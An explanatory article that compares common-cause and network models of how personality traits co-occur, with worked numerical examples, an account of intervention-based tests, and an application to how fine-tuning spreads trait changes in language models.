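# Why personality traits go together: shared causes and direct links between behaviors, in people and in language models

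## Personality traits and the two explanations of why they go together

Personality psychology is the study of lasting differences in how people think, feel and act. A trait is one of these differences, for example how tidy someone is or how quickly they get angry. Some traits tend to go together. People who seem moody also tend to be anxious and to feel helpless, and talkative people tend to be more cheerful and adventurous than quiet ones. This does not follow from what the words mean, since talkative people could have been no more cheerful than anyone else.

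Psychologists have two main explanations for why personality traits go together. According to the common-cause model, talkativeness and cheerfulness go together because something unobserved, called extraversion, produces both. In the network model, the two can reinforce each other without a shared cause. Talking to people brings friends and invitations, which lift a person's mood, and a good mood makes the person talk more.

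### Items, facets and domains

Researchers find this pattern mostly through questionnaires. Each question or statement, such as "I like to go to parties", is called an item, and respondents mark how well it describes them. For any two items, researchers can compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near 0 means that high scorers on one item are about as likely as low scorers to score high on the other. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and a negative correlation means that high scores on one item tend to go with low scores on the other.

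A questionnaire with 120 items has 7,140 pairwise correlations, too many to read one at a time. Researchers condense them with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. In *Why do traits come together?*, Mottus and Allerhand (2018) describe component analysis geometrically. Each item is an axis in a space, and each respondent is an arrow from the center to the point that marks their answers. If the arrows point evenly in all directions, there is nothing to summarize. If many of them lie along one line, with people who like parties, company and talking at one end and people who like none of these at the other, the procedure finds that line because it is the direction in which people differ most. It then removes all the variation along that line and searches the remainder for the next one. The resulting short list of directions describes how the arrows line up, but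 the procedure cannot determine why they do.

When the pool of items is broad, five directions usually appear: neuroticism (proneness to bad moods), extraversion (sociability and energy), openness to experience (curiosity and a taste for novelty), agreeableness (kindness and willingness to give way) and conscientiousness (self-control and diligence). *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications* (McCrae and John, 1992) presents them as the basic dimensions of a hierarchy. Each of these five domains divides into facets, narrower traits such as gregariousness within extraversion, and facets divide into nuances, the very specific tendencies that single items capture.

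The lower levels matter because a domain score hides differences between people. Someone who scores high on extraversion may be sociable, happy, energetic or dominant, as *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* points out in describing a public questionnaire with six facets in each domain. Psychologists agree much less about facets than about domains. Common inventories have 10 to 45 facets, according to *A facet atlas*, and facets with similar names may cover different content. Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Nuanced HEXACO*, cite findings that most five-factor items carry some variation of their own that is partly heritable and stable over time, which suggests that nuances are more than noise in the answers.

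Even the number of domains is somewhat disputed. Mottus and Allerhand note that the five domains replicate well when researchers use an existing questionnaire in a new country, but less well when they define traits from scratch in each culture. Some researchers find that two, three or six dimensions replicate better.

### One cause behind many behaviors

The common-cause model turns the summary into a claim about how the answers arise. For each item,

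item score = loading × latent trait + residual.

The latent trait is the unobserved variable, here a person's level of extraversion. The loading is how strongly the trait is related to the item. The residual is everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad memory of one particular party or a mistake in marking the answer. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2016) gives the general form for many items and several latent traits, but one trait is enough to show how the model works.

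Suppose all scores are on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that liking parties has a loading of 0.7 and liking people a loading of 0.6. We get the correlation between the two items by multiplying their equations together and averaging over respondents. The residuals are unrelated to the trait and to each other, so every term that contains a residual averages to zero. This leaves 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.42, where the 1 is the variance of the trait. In general, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Much of the model's appeal is that it can produce a whole table of correlations from just one loading per item.

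The shared-cause explanation assumes local independence, meaning that the items no longer correlate once the latent trait is held constant. Among people with exactly the same level of extraversion, knowing who likes parties should not help predict who likes people. This assumption is easy to violate. Epskamp and colleagues cite a health questionnaire with one item on walking more than a kilometer and another on walking a few hundred meters. Anyone who can do the longer walk can do the shorter one, so the two answers are related even among people with the same underlying health. They also mention fatigue and poor concentration, two problems that accompany depression. Fatigue makes it harder to concentrate, regardless of how depressed a person is.

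Researchers often let selected pairs of residuals correlate until the model fits better. Epskamp and colleagues criticize this practice because readers can then hardly tell how researchers arrived at the final model. A trait theorist may instead add a narrower latent trait to account for the leftover correlation. This is legitimate because the trait hierarchy already includes facets and nuances, but Mottus and Allerhand observe that each added trait makes the theory less simple.

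The equation also doesn't specify what a latent trait is. Some psychologists closely associated with the five domains claim only to describe how people differ. But in *The Five-Factor Theory of Personality* (2008), Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed one of the standard questionnaires, treat the domains as real causes inside people. They describe traits as "deeper psychological entities that can only be inferred from behavior and experience" and call them basic tendencies. They distinguish these sharply from characteristic adaptations, which are the habits, skills, attitudes and relationships that a person develops under the influence of both traits and surroundings. For example, gregariousness is a basic tendency, and social skills, a wide circle of friends and club memberships are adaptations that express it. Particular acts come last in this sequence. McCrae and Costa give the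 example of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who was very low in gregariousness, leaving Paris for the countryside.

In this theory, experience shapes the adaptations but has no direct effect on the traits, which depend on biology. McCrae and Costa argue this because the same five factors appear in every culture where researchers have tried a translated questionnaire, parents have little lasting effect on their children's traits, and people largely keep their rank order through adult life (perhaps four-fifths of the true variation is stable). They think these findings make sense only if something insulates traits from the environment. They grant that brain injury, medication and psychotherapy for depression can change traits, but say they do so by altering the traits' biological basis.

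Mottus and Allerhand doubt that heritability and stability are strong evidence for real traits, because these may be properties of the separate characteristics that make up a trait score. A sum of heritable items will be heritable even if the items are unrelated. They compare trait scores to socioeconomic status, a composite of such things as education, occupation and income. It correlates with nearly every good outcome in life, but few would conclude that a single hidden cause produces a person's diploma, job and salary. The objection seems right, but it does not as easily explain why the same five domains recur across cultures. Mottus and Allerhand allow that this recurrence may be evidence for real traits, though the weaker results from newly defined traits are a reason not to read too much into it.

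### Behaviors that act on one another

The best-known statement of the alternative is *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium* (Cramer et al., 2012). It proposes that feelings, thoughts and behaviors go together because they depend on one another directly. Its main example is that liking parties depends on liking people. On this view, "extraversion" is a name for a densely connected region of the network, much as "traffic jam" is a name for many cars blocking one another. Extraversion doesn't exist apart from the feelings, thoughts and behaviors in that region, so it can't be what causes someone to go to a party.

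Cramer and colleagues allow for causal, homeostatic and logical links between behaviors. In a causal link, one behavior leads to another. For example, going to parties brings new friends, who bring further invitations. Homeostatic links keep a system near a balance. After a crowded weekend a person may want quiet, and after enough quiet may want company again. A logical link depends on what the behaviors are. Parties consist of people, so someone who dislikes people has little to enjoy at one. They also apply the idea to the genetics of personality and to mental disorders.

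Behaviors in different domains can also be directly linked. Mottus and Allerhand suggest that keeping promises, which questionnaires count as conscientiousness, makes a person seem cooperative, which they count as agreeableness. Scores on those two domains typically correlate above 0.30. A theory with five separate causes needs an additional mechanism to explain that correlation, whereas a network would be expected to produce it.

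The same authors write the network as a rule for change over time, yₜ = yₜ₋₁W, where yₜ lists a person's levels on all the characteristics at time t and W is a table of weights. Each off-diagonal entry in W is the amount by which one characteristic raises or lowers another at the next step, and each diagonal entry is the degree to which a characteristic preserves its own level. If the diagonal entries are all 1 and the others all 0, no characteristic influences another and the personality never changes. People may differ in their weights as well as their levels. For example, parties may cheer one person up and wear another out.

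Most studies have only one round of answers per person, so researchers cannot observe such influences directly. They draw the network from partial correlations instead. Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, explain the procedure. Each item is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their answers still correlate after the analyst has controlled for all the other items. With three items the formula is

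partial correlation of 1 and 2 = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)),

where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between items 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose that liking people affects the number of a person's friends only by way of parties. If liking people correlates 0.6 with liking parties, and liking parties 0.5 with number of friends, then liking people will correlate 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with number of friends. Controlling for parties gives 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0 in the numerator, so the analyst draws no edge between liking people and having friends. In real samples chance keeps such values from being exactly zero, and most analysts use a method that shrinks the small ones to zero and keeps the larger ones.

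An edge between two items suggests a causal link but does not prove one. If every relevant variable is in the network, an edge can mean that one item causes the other, that each affects the other, or that both cause a third item that the analyst has controlled for. If a relevant variable is missing, the edge may come from that variable instead. This is a problem for the network model, because a latent trait is a missing variable of this kind. Take the earlier example with loadings of 0.7 for parties and 0.6 for people, and add talkativeness with a loading of 0.5. The single common cause produces correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. Controlling for extraversion would bring all of them to zero, but nobody can observe extraversion. Controlling for talkativeness, the only other variable that can be measured here, lowers the correlation between parties and people only from 0.42 to about 0.35,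 so an edge remains.

Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, prove the general result that a single common cause produces a network in which every item connects to every other. Critics had worried that partial correlations remove whatever the items share, which would leave such a network with no edges. A tight cluster of edges around the party items is therefore no evidence against a latent trait, and Epskamp and Fried treat such clusters as a possible sign of one. A missing edge is better evidence against a single common cause, provided that the shrinking method did not delete a real edge.

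The two models are also compatible, and much of the dispute is about how much of the correlations each explains. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of the items "Am indifferent to the feelings of others" and "Inquire about others' well-being". These probably influence each other, but it would be far-fetched to assume that no trait lies behind either. They therefore propose a mixed model, in which latent traits account for part of the correlations and a network among the residuals accounts for the rest.

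### Patterns across people and mechanisms inside them

The correlations so far compare many people at one moment, but most readers will take both explanations to describe something that happens inside a person. Patterns across people can differ from patterns within a person, and can even run in the opposite direction. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give speed and accuracy as an example. Faster people are often more accurate than slower ones, yet any one person makes more errors when hurrying. In their data on more than 4,000 children and adolescents, who had to stop themselves from pressing a button, some relations between brain activity and performance also reversed between the two levels. They explain that inferring one level from the other requires assuming that the same statistical process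 governs every individual and does not change over time.

That study concerned cognitive control, but similar mismatches occur with feelings and habits. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes an analysis in which fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people. Within individuals, the relation varied. Some people showed none, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

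Traits can also correlate across people without any mechanism within a person that links them. Mottus and Allerhand mention that groups of people may settle into environments that favor certain combinations of characteristics, or grow more alike by spending time together. For example, a town with a large university might end up with many residents who are both bookish and fond of foreign food, even though neither taste caused the other and the two have no common cause.

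Methodologists have long argued over this issue for latent traits. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden held in 2003 that the standard model supports causal claims only about differences between people. On their view, differences in extraversion may cause differences in party-going across a population without extraversion causing any individual's behavior. Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits that objection with making clear how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are.

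Trait theorists have a fair reply to the 2003 position. In a population made up entirely of clones of one extravert, extraversion could not correlate with party-going, because nobody would differ from anybody else. The clones would still go to parties, presumably for the same reason as the original extravert. The reply shows that traits could be causes inside individuals even when a lack of variation hides their effects. To show that they are, a researcher has to follow individual people over time, or change something in them and see what else changes.

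### Language models

Researchers routinely change something in a language model and look for side effects. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it writes by repeatedly choosing among them. Its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions on enormous amounts of text. Because that text comes from all kinds of writers, a pretrained model can continue a sermon, a quarrel or a physics lecture in a suitable voice.

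A model at this stage is not yet a reliable assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further, either on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards for responses that people or other programs judge to be good. This changes the weights, so the effects last into every later conversation. A developer or user can also prompt the model by putting instructions into the text it continues, such as a request to answer like a shy librarian. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so its effect normally lasts only as long as the instructions remain in the text.

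A persona is a character, with its own set of traits, that a language model enacts, such as a shy librarian or the helpful assistant that most users meet. Human writing contains many shy librarians but very few who are also reckless gamblers, so a model trained on it may have learned which traits go together. According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning mostly selects one of the characters that a language model learned in pretraining. The persona would then be a common cause of the traits. But fine-tuning might also change particular behaviors that support or suppress one another more directly, which would be closer to a network.

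Developers have a practical reason to want to know why a model's traits go together. They often want to change one behavior, such as how much a model flatters its users, while keeping the model as warm and patient as it was. If flattery and warmth depend on the same thing inside the model, training against flattery will tend to reduce warmth too, and a developer who tests only for flattery will miss the change. A shared cause could also be useful, if training for honesty in a few situations made a model more careful in many others.

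This kind of question is easier to study in language models than in people, because a researcher can copy a model exactly, fine-tune the copy on one trait, and give both versions the same tests, which is impossible with a person. But comparisons across many different models have the same problem as comparisons across people. Two traits may go together across companies' models because the companies train for both, even if neither trait affects the other within any one model.

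## What each explanation predicts when one behavior is changed

Suppose a survey asks people how often they go to parties, how talkative they are and how cheerful they are. Party-going correlates 0.56 with talkativeness and 0.48 with cheerfulness, and talkativeness correlates 0.42 with cheerfulness. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A common cause with loadings of 0.8 for party-going, 0.7 for talkativeness and 0.6 for cheerfulness reproduces all three correlations exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

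A network without a hidden variable fits just as well. Suppose one extra unit of party-going directly adds 0.56 units to talkativeness and 0.357 to cheerfulness, and one extra unit of talkativeness adds 0.220 to cheerfulness. (A unit is one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person and the average.) Party-going then raises cheerfulness both directly and through talkativeness, by a total of 0.357 + 0.56 × 0.220 = 0.48. The correlation between talkativeness and cheerfulness is 0.42, of which 0.220 comes from talkativeness raising cheerfulness and 0.56 × 0.357 = 0.200 comes from party-going raising both.

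A larger survey would not distinguish the two models, because both imply the same correlations however many people answer. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, prove a related result for yes-or-no items. The Ising model, a type of network model, gives every pattern of answers exactly the same probability as a certain class of latent variable models. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, review many more such connections and recommend treating the two families of models as complementary.

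Two models that fit equally well may not be equally believable. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that a natural restriction in one kind of model often has no clear meaning in the equivalent model of the other kind. For example, a model with a single common cause of ten behaviors needs ten loadings, while the equivalent network needs 45 links whose strengths must all happen to fit the same pattern.

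### Forcing one behavior up or down

The two models make different predictions when something external changes a behavior. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, uses the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it doesn't have to be a deliberate act, so a burst pipe that closes a dance hall could count.

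Suppose friends drag someone to parties until their party-going is one unit higher, and have no other effect. In the common-cause model, the person becomes no more talkative or cheerful, because those behaviors depend on extraversion, which has not changed. In the network, talkativeness rises by 0.56 and cheerfulness by 0.48. The table gives the changes in party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness, in that order.

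| What changes from outside | Common-cause model | Network model |
|---|---|---|
| Party-going, up by 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.56, 0.48 |
| Talkativeness, up by 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.22 |
| Cheerfulness, up by 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| The common cause, up by 1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | (no such variable) |

In the network, forcing talkativeness up raises cheerfulness by 0.22, about half of what you might expect from their correlation of 0.42. The rest of that correlation came from party-going, which has not changed.

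Epskamp and colleagues draw the same contrast for symptoms of depression. If insomnia contributes to feelings of worthlessness, then a treatment that improves only sleep should also reduce those feelings. If the two symptoms go together solely because of an underlying depression, improving only sleep will not reduce them. Mottus and Allerhand compare behaviors under a common cause to umbrellas, which indicate rain but don't cause it. On this view, a behavior with a high loading is no better a target for change than one with a low loading. In a network, the best target is a central behavior, one with strong links to many others. But those links also pull it back toward its usual level, so it may be especially hard to change.

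An experiment that forces up only cheerfulness could not tell the two models apart, because neither predicts any change in the other two behaviors. Finding no change would count only against networks in which the forced behavior affects the others. One such network reverses all the arrows and still fits the same three correlations. In it, each unit of cheerfulness directly adds 0.42 to talkativeness and 0.297 to party-going, and each unit of talkativeness adds 0.435 to party-going. Forcing cheerfulness up by one unit in that network would raise talkativeness by 0.42 and party-going by a total of 0.48.

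A researcher could also try to change the link between two behaviors. If people go only to parties where the music is too loud for conversation, party-going may stop making them talkative, and the correlation between the two should fall. The common-cause model has no direct link between the behaviors, so, as Epskamp and colleagues note, the correlation can change only if the trait's influence or the amount of noise in the behaviors changes. They add that strengthening the links in a network can produce tipping points. A person whose depressive symptoms are weakly linked might become depressed only after the death of a spouse, while someone with strongly linked symptoms might become depressed after an annoying phone call.

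### The general forms

If a common cause explains the behaviors, raising the latent trait changes each one by its loading times the increase in the trait. Talkativeness should therefore change 7/8 as much as party-going, whether a drug or a course of therapy raised the trait.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, turn this proportionality into a test. They prove that if a treatment affects the items only through a single latent trait, the change in each item divided by its loading must be the same for all items. If a randomized treatment changes one item but not another, the single-cause account is false, even if it fits the correlations well. The same condition applies to anything else connected to the items only through the trait, including later life outcomes.

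A failed test doesn't show that the items affect one another, because there might be two latent traits, or a treatment might act on some items directly. Passing doesn't rule out direct links either, since the theorem still holds if the items affect one another.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the common-cause model rules out. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt test a strict version in which items have no effects of their own on anything later. Epskamp and colleagues allow such effects, because insomnia can cause bags under the eyes even if only depression links it to other symptoms. So if items have unequal effects on later outcomes, that is a problem only for the strict version, but if they respond unequally to a treatment that was supposed to work through the trait, that is a problem for both.

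For a linear network, let x be the list of behavior levels, B the table of direct effects and e the list of outside influences. Then

x = Bx + e, so x = (I − B)⁻¹e,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of (I − B)⁻¹ are total effects. As long as influences die out as they travel, this matrix equals I + B + B² + …, where B contains the direct links, B² the two-step routes, and so on. In the example, a push on party-going has direct effects of 0.56 and 0.357, and one two-step effect of 0.56 × 0.220 = 0.123 on cheerfulness. There are no longer routes.

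If a network contains loops, pushing a behavior has a different effect from holding it at a new level. Suppose a one-unit rise in talkativeness raises cheerfulness by 0.5 units, and vice versa. A lasting one-unit push on talkativeness raises cheerfulness, which raises talkativeness further, until talkativeness has risen by 1.33 units and cheerfulness by 0.67. Holding talkativeness exactly one unit above its old level raises cheerfulness by 0.5 units.

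Mottus and Allerhand's updating rule, yₜ = yₜ₋₁W, shows how these effects change over time. If we use the weights from the worked example and assume that no behavior tends to preserve its own level, a single push on party-going raises talkativeness by 0.56 and cheerfulness by 0.357 at the next step. One step later, cheerfulness is 0.123 above its original level, and after that the effect is gone. If the push recurs at every step, talkativeness settles 0.56 higher and cheerfulness 0.48 higher, as in the table. A network therefore doesn't always predict lasting change. Mottus and Allerhand suggest that this may be why researchers have found so few specific experiences that reliably shape traits. An experience that affects one characteristic may wear off as the others pull it back, while one that changes the links could have a more permanent effect.

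### One framework for both accounts

Mottus and Allerhand also argue that the network framework is general enough to include latent traits. They return to the picture of each person as an arrow and add forces that pull on it. Genes, surroundings, other people and latent traits can all be forces, and together they pull toward some target profile. The table of weights then takes the form

W = QΛQ⁻¹.

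The first column of Q is the target profile, and its other columns are arbitrary directions at right angles to the target. Λ has a 1 in the first diagonal position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a person's profile by this W keeps the part along the target and removes the rest. If the target is (0.8, 0.7, 0.6), everyone ends up with party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness in those proportions, as they would if a single trait produced all three without noise. Mottus and Allerhand present this as a conceptual model that researchers cannot currently estimate from data.

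When the trait is written into the links between behaviors in this way, the framework loses the prediction that most clearly distinguishes a trait from a network, which is that changing one behavior leaves the others unchanged. With the target above, the weight from one behavior to another is the product of their two target values divided by 1.49, the sum of the squared target values. A one-unit push on party-going therefore raises party-going by 0.43, talkativeness by 0.38 and cheerfulness by 0.32 one step later. The common-cause model predicts no change in talkativeness or cheerfulness.

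The framework can represent both accounts if the trait is added as a variable, with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the behaviors and no weights from the behaviors back to the trait. Mottus and Allerhand allow for this once researchers can observe what a latent factor consists of. Researchers still have to find out whether the added variable exists.

### Why training rarely changes one behavior alone

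Real interventions seldom change only one thing, unlike the one in the example. People who drag someone to parties also provide company, conversation and probably alcohol, each of which might affect cheerfulness directly. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several variables at once "fat-handed". Psychological interventions are especially likely to be fat-handed, because they can't adjust one feeling directly. They work through instructions, conversations and tasks, which usually affect attention, mood and motivation as well.

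Fine-tuning a language model has the same difficulty. A developer who wants a more honest model may train it on honest answers, but those answers will also have some level of warmth, caution and confidence. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that their training data never cleanly elicited a single trait for this reason. Even examples that isolated honesty would not solve the problem, because many behaviors may depend on the weights that training adjusts. If, as the persona selection model suggests, the easiest way to produce honest answers is to make the whole persona more scrupulous, training will change a cause that many traits share.

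In that case, the common-cause model also predicts spread. Suppose that training for party-going raises extraversion by 0.5. Talkativeness will then rise by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and cheerfulness by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. In the worked network, a push of 0.625 on party-going alone produces the same increases, 0.625 × 0.56 = 0.35 and 0.625 × 0.48 = 0.30. So even the exact sizes of the spillovers from one training run can't distinguish the models here. A second run that trains talkativeness would be more useful, because the network predicts that party-going won't change, while the common-cause model predicts that it will if the training moves the shared cause.

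### Derived tests for spillover

Several runs together allow stricter tests. The tests below are derivations from the two models and do not rest on data. Write S(A→B) for the spillover from A to B, meaning the change in trait B after training for trait A. Assume that there is one shared cause, that training for A moves it by an amount a(A), and that training has no other effect except perhaps on A itself. Then for any other trait B,

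S(A→B) = a(A) × loading(B).

Now take two trained traits, A and B, and two further traits, C and D, that are only measured. Multiplying out gives

S(A→C) · S(B→D) = S(A→D) · S(B→C),

because both sides equal a(A) × a(B) × loading(C) × loading(D).

Suppose the example also includes adventurousness, with a loading of 0.5. Training for party-going again raises extraversion by 0.5, and training for talkativeness raises it by 0.2. The first training raises cheerfulness by 0.30 and adventurousness by 0.25, and the second raises them by 0.12 and 0.10. The products 0.30 × 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.12 both equal 0.030. If party-going instead raised only cheerfulness and talkativeness raised only adventurousness, the first product would be positive and the second would be zero.

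The test doesn't require estimating the loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove the corresponding theorem for questionnaire items. If a variable is related to the items only through one latent trait, each item's difference from a baseline condition must equal a number specific to the item times a number specific to the condition. Their statistical test, which allows for sampling error, requires at least two items and three conditions. For a language model, the conditions could be the original model and two fine-tuned copies. The algebra resembles that of vanishing tetrads, a check on correlations that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. That check can't be done with only three behaviors, which is why a common cause could fit the first example perfectly.

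Some networks also pass the four-way test. If party-going and talkativeness affect cheerfulness and adventurousness only through a fifth behavior, such as making friends, each spillover is the changed behavior's effect on making friends times the effect of making friends on the other behavior. This is the same product form, with an ordinary behavior in place of the latent trait. A true common cause can also fail the test if a trait is near the top of its scale and has little room to rise. The test is therefore better at ruling out a simple common cause than at confirming one.

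Asymmetry is weaker evidence than it may appear. With the numbers above, training for party-going raises talkativeness by 0.35, while training for talkativeness raises party-going by only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This looks like an arrow that is stronger in one direction, but it arises because one training moved the shared cause further than the other did. The common-cause model does limit the pattern of asymmetries. For any three traits that are each trained in turn,

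S(A→B) · S(B→C) · S(C→A) = S(B→A) · S(C→B) · S(A→C).

Both sides contain the same three amounts of training and the same three loadings. Their equality is informative only when influence runs in both directions. The worked network passes this test trivially because each side contains a zero, which makes both sides equal zero.

Drift, the part of a change that appears whichever trait is targeted, can be mistaken for a shared cause. Suppose that any fine-tuning raises cheerfulness by 0.2 and lowers adventurousness by 0.1, and that nothing else changes. Both products are then 0.2 × (−0.1), so the four-way test passes exactly, even though targeting a particular trait had no effect of its own. Drift can also make the test fail when there is a shared cause. Adding the same drift to the earlier spillovers changes 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.50 and 0.15, and 0.12 and 0.10 to 0.32 and 0.00. The products are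 now 0 and 0.048, so the test fails.

Fine-tuning another copy on neutral examples and subtracting its changes before multiplying fixes both problems. If the changes were only drift, this leaves nothing to test, while spillovers from a real common cause return to product form. This works even if the neutral training moves the shared cause a little, because the subtraction reduces a(A) by the same amount for every measured trait.

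Holding an intermediate behavior fixed can help tell the explanations apart when the product tests cannot. In the worked network, forcing party-going up by one unit while holding talkativeness fixed raises cheerfulness by 0.357 instead of 0.48, because party-going can no longer affect cheerfulness through talkativeness. If party-going affected cheerfulness only through talkativeness, cheerfulness would not change. Under a common cause, training that raises extraversion by 0.5 raises cheerfulness by 0.30 whether or not talkativeness is held fixed.

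Statistically controlling for talkativeness cannot replace actually holding it fixed. Both models imply the same correlations, so they also give the same partial correlation between party-going and cheerfulness after controlling for talkativeness (about 0.33).

The method used to hold talkativeness fixed must also leave the shared cause unchanged. A developer might hold talkativeness fixed by adding examples of quiet answers to the training data. If those examples also weaken the shared cause, cheerfulness will rise less than before, and it will look as if the effect had passed through talkativeness. The result is easier to interpret if cheerfulness rises just as much with talkativeness fixed. That is evidence against a route through talkativeness, though party-going might still affect cheerfulness directly.

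## Questionnaire correlations in people

Researchers who give people a questionnaire once, without changing anything, can try to distinguish shared causes from direct links only by looking for patterns of correlation that one of the two would not easily produce.

### From item maps to sparse networks

Cramer and colleagues, whose paper introduced the party example, compared a trait to a flock of birds, which exists only because the birds move together. As part of their case, they drew questionnaire items from the five domains as points and the relations between them as lines. Closely related items formed clusters, but five latent traits would also produce such clusters.

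In *Fundamental Questions in Personality* (2012), a published commentary on the paper, Wilt, Condon and colleagues agreed that a statistical factor is not automatically a real thing inside people. But they thought Cramer and colleagues had overlooked the best candidates for a common cause. Hans Eysenck, Jeffrey Gray and other theorists had traced the main dimensions of personality to biological systems that lie between genes and behavior. For example, a brain system that makes some people respond more strongly to rewards might make them both more talkative and more cheerful. Wilt and colleagues cited regular patterns of behavior in young children and animals as support. These patterns are suggestive, though a toddler's habits could also reinforce one another.

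They also complained about the items. "I feel anxious when interacting with other people" mixes a feeling with a social situation, so it may not be a suitable basic unit for a network. Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012), in *Passing to the Functionalists Instead of Passing Them By*, argued that Cramer and colleagues had neglected explanations based on the purposes of behaviors. Someone may go to parties and phone friends because they want company. That goal would be a common cause of both behaviors, but a much narrower one than extraversion. Cramer and colleagues replied in *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?* (2012). Their title contrasts temperature, which causes thermometer readings, with a flock, which is made up of its birds.

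Wilt and colleagues noticed that neuroticism items lay near conscientiousness items on the map, and extraversion items near agreeableness items. Factor analyses of the five domains usually group them differently, with extraversion and openness in one group and the other three in the second. This difference offered a possible test, but in 2012, as Cramer and colleagues acknowledged, nobody had the statistical tools to test a network against such a grouping.

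Users of structural equation modeling, a family of methods that separates latent variables from measurement noise, also objected that a simple network treats each answer as if it were the behavior itself. In the earlier example, liking people affects the number of a person's friends only by way of parties, with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30. If answers about parties are noisy and correlate only 0.8 with how much people really like parties, the first two correlations fall to 0.48 and 0.40, while the third stays at 0.30. Controlling for the noisy answers then leaves a partial correlation of 0.13 between liking people and having friends, so the analyst may draw an edge where there is no direct link. Measuring each behavior with several items would help, but separating the behavior from the noise this way brings latent variables back into the model.

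In *State of the aRt personality research* (2015), Costantini, Epskamp and colleagues analyzed the answers of 964 people, mostly women and on average 21 years old, to a 60-item questionnaire covering six domains of personality. The sixth domain, honesty-humility, includes traits such as fairness and modesty. Each domain has four facets, and each facet score is the average of two or three items. They estimated the partial correlations among the 24 facets with the adaptive LASSO, a method that shrinks weak links toward zero more than strong ones.

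Half of the 276 possible edges remained. The 98 positive edges had an average weight of 0.11, and the 40 negative edges had an average weight of 0.07, ignoring sign. Costantini and colleagues then used three measures to find the most central facets. A facet's strength is the sum of its edge weights, ignoring sign. The other two measures treat stronger edges as shorter distances. Closeness is high for a facet with short paths to all the others, and betweenness counts the shortest paths between other facets that pass through the facet. Fairness had the highest strength and betweenness, and prudence had the highest closeness.

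Costantini and colleagues infer that if someone becomes more reckless, much of their personality should change too. They also speculate that if a person is greedy, immodest and insincere but still fair, their fairness may make it harder for the lack of honesty-humility to spread to other traits. Modesty seemed to matter much less, because it was connected to only four other traits, and most of these were already connected to one another.

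These readings assume that the edges are causal. Costantini and colleagues acknowledge that an edge may instead come from the content of the items or from a latent variable outside the network. Their data come from a single round of answers, so they don't show whether people who became more reckless also changed in other ways.

The method also favors sparse networks. The LASSO finds the right network if the data come from a sparse one, but a common cause produces a dense network of weak edges. If ten items each have a loading of 0.5 on one trait, every pair correlates 0.25, and after controlling for the other eight items every pair still has a partial correlation of 0.25 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.083. All 45 edges are real, but each is weak enough for the LASSO to remove it. An analyst who gets a sparse network has therefore learned little about whether a common cause exists.

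### Items that belong to more than one domain

The simplest common-cause model of a whole questionnaire has each item load on one domain only, with no correlations among the residuals. Such models usually fit badly. In Costantini and colleagues' data, prudence, a facet of conscientiousness, had shorter paths to patience, sociability and social self-esteem than to the other facets of conscientiousness. This could be because a prudent person thinks before speaking, which looks like self-control but also makes quarrels less likely.

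Ignoring an item's second loading can make unrelated domains appear correlated. Suppose extraversion and agreeableness are uncorrelated, and every extraversion item has a loading of 0.6 on extraversion and 0.3 on agreeableness. Each agreeableness item has a loading of 0.6 on agreeableness alone. An extraversion item will then correlate 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with an agreeableness item. If the analyst sets the second loadings to zero, the model can reproduce that 0.18 only if the two domains correlate, and their estimated correlation is about 0.45. If only some extraversion items have a second loading, no single correlation between the domains can match all the data, so the model fits badly.

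Because the five domains correlate, some psychologists have proposed a general factor of personality, a single dimension above all five. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, investigate whether omitting second loadings could produce this factor and similar ones. If it does, evolutionary theories about the general factor may be explaining a side effect of the analysis.

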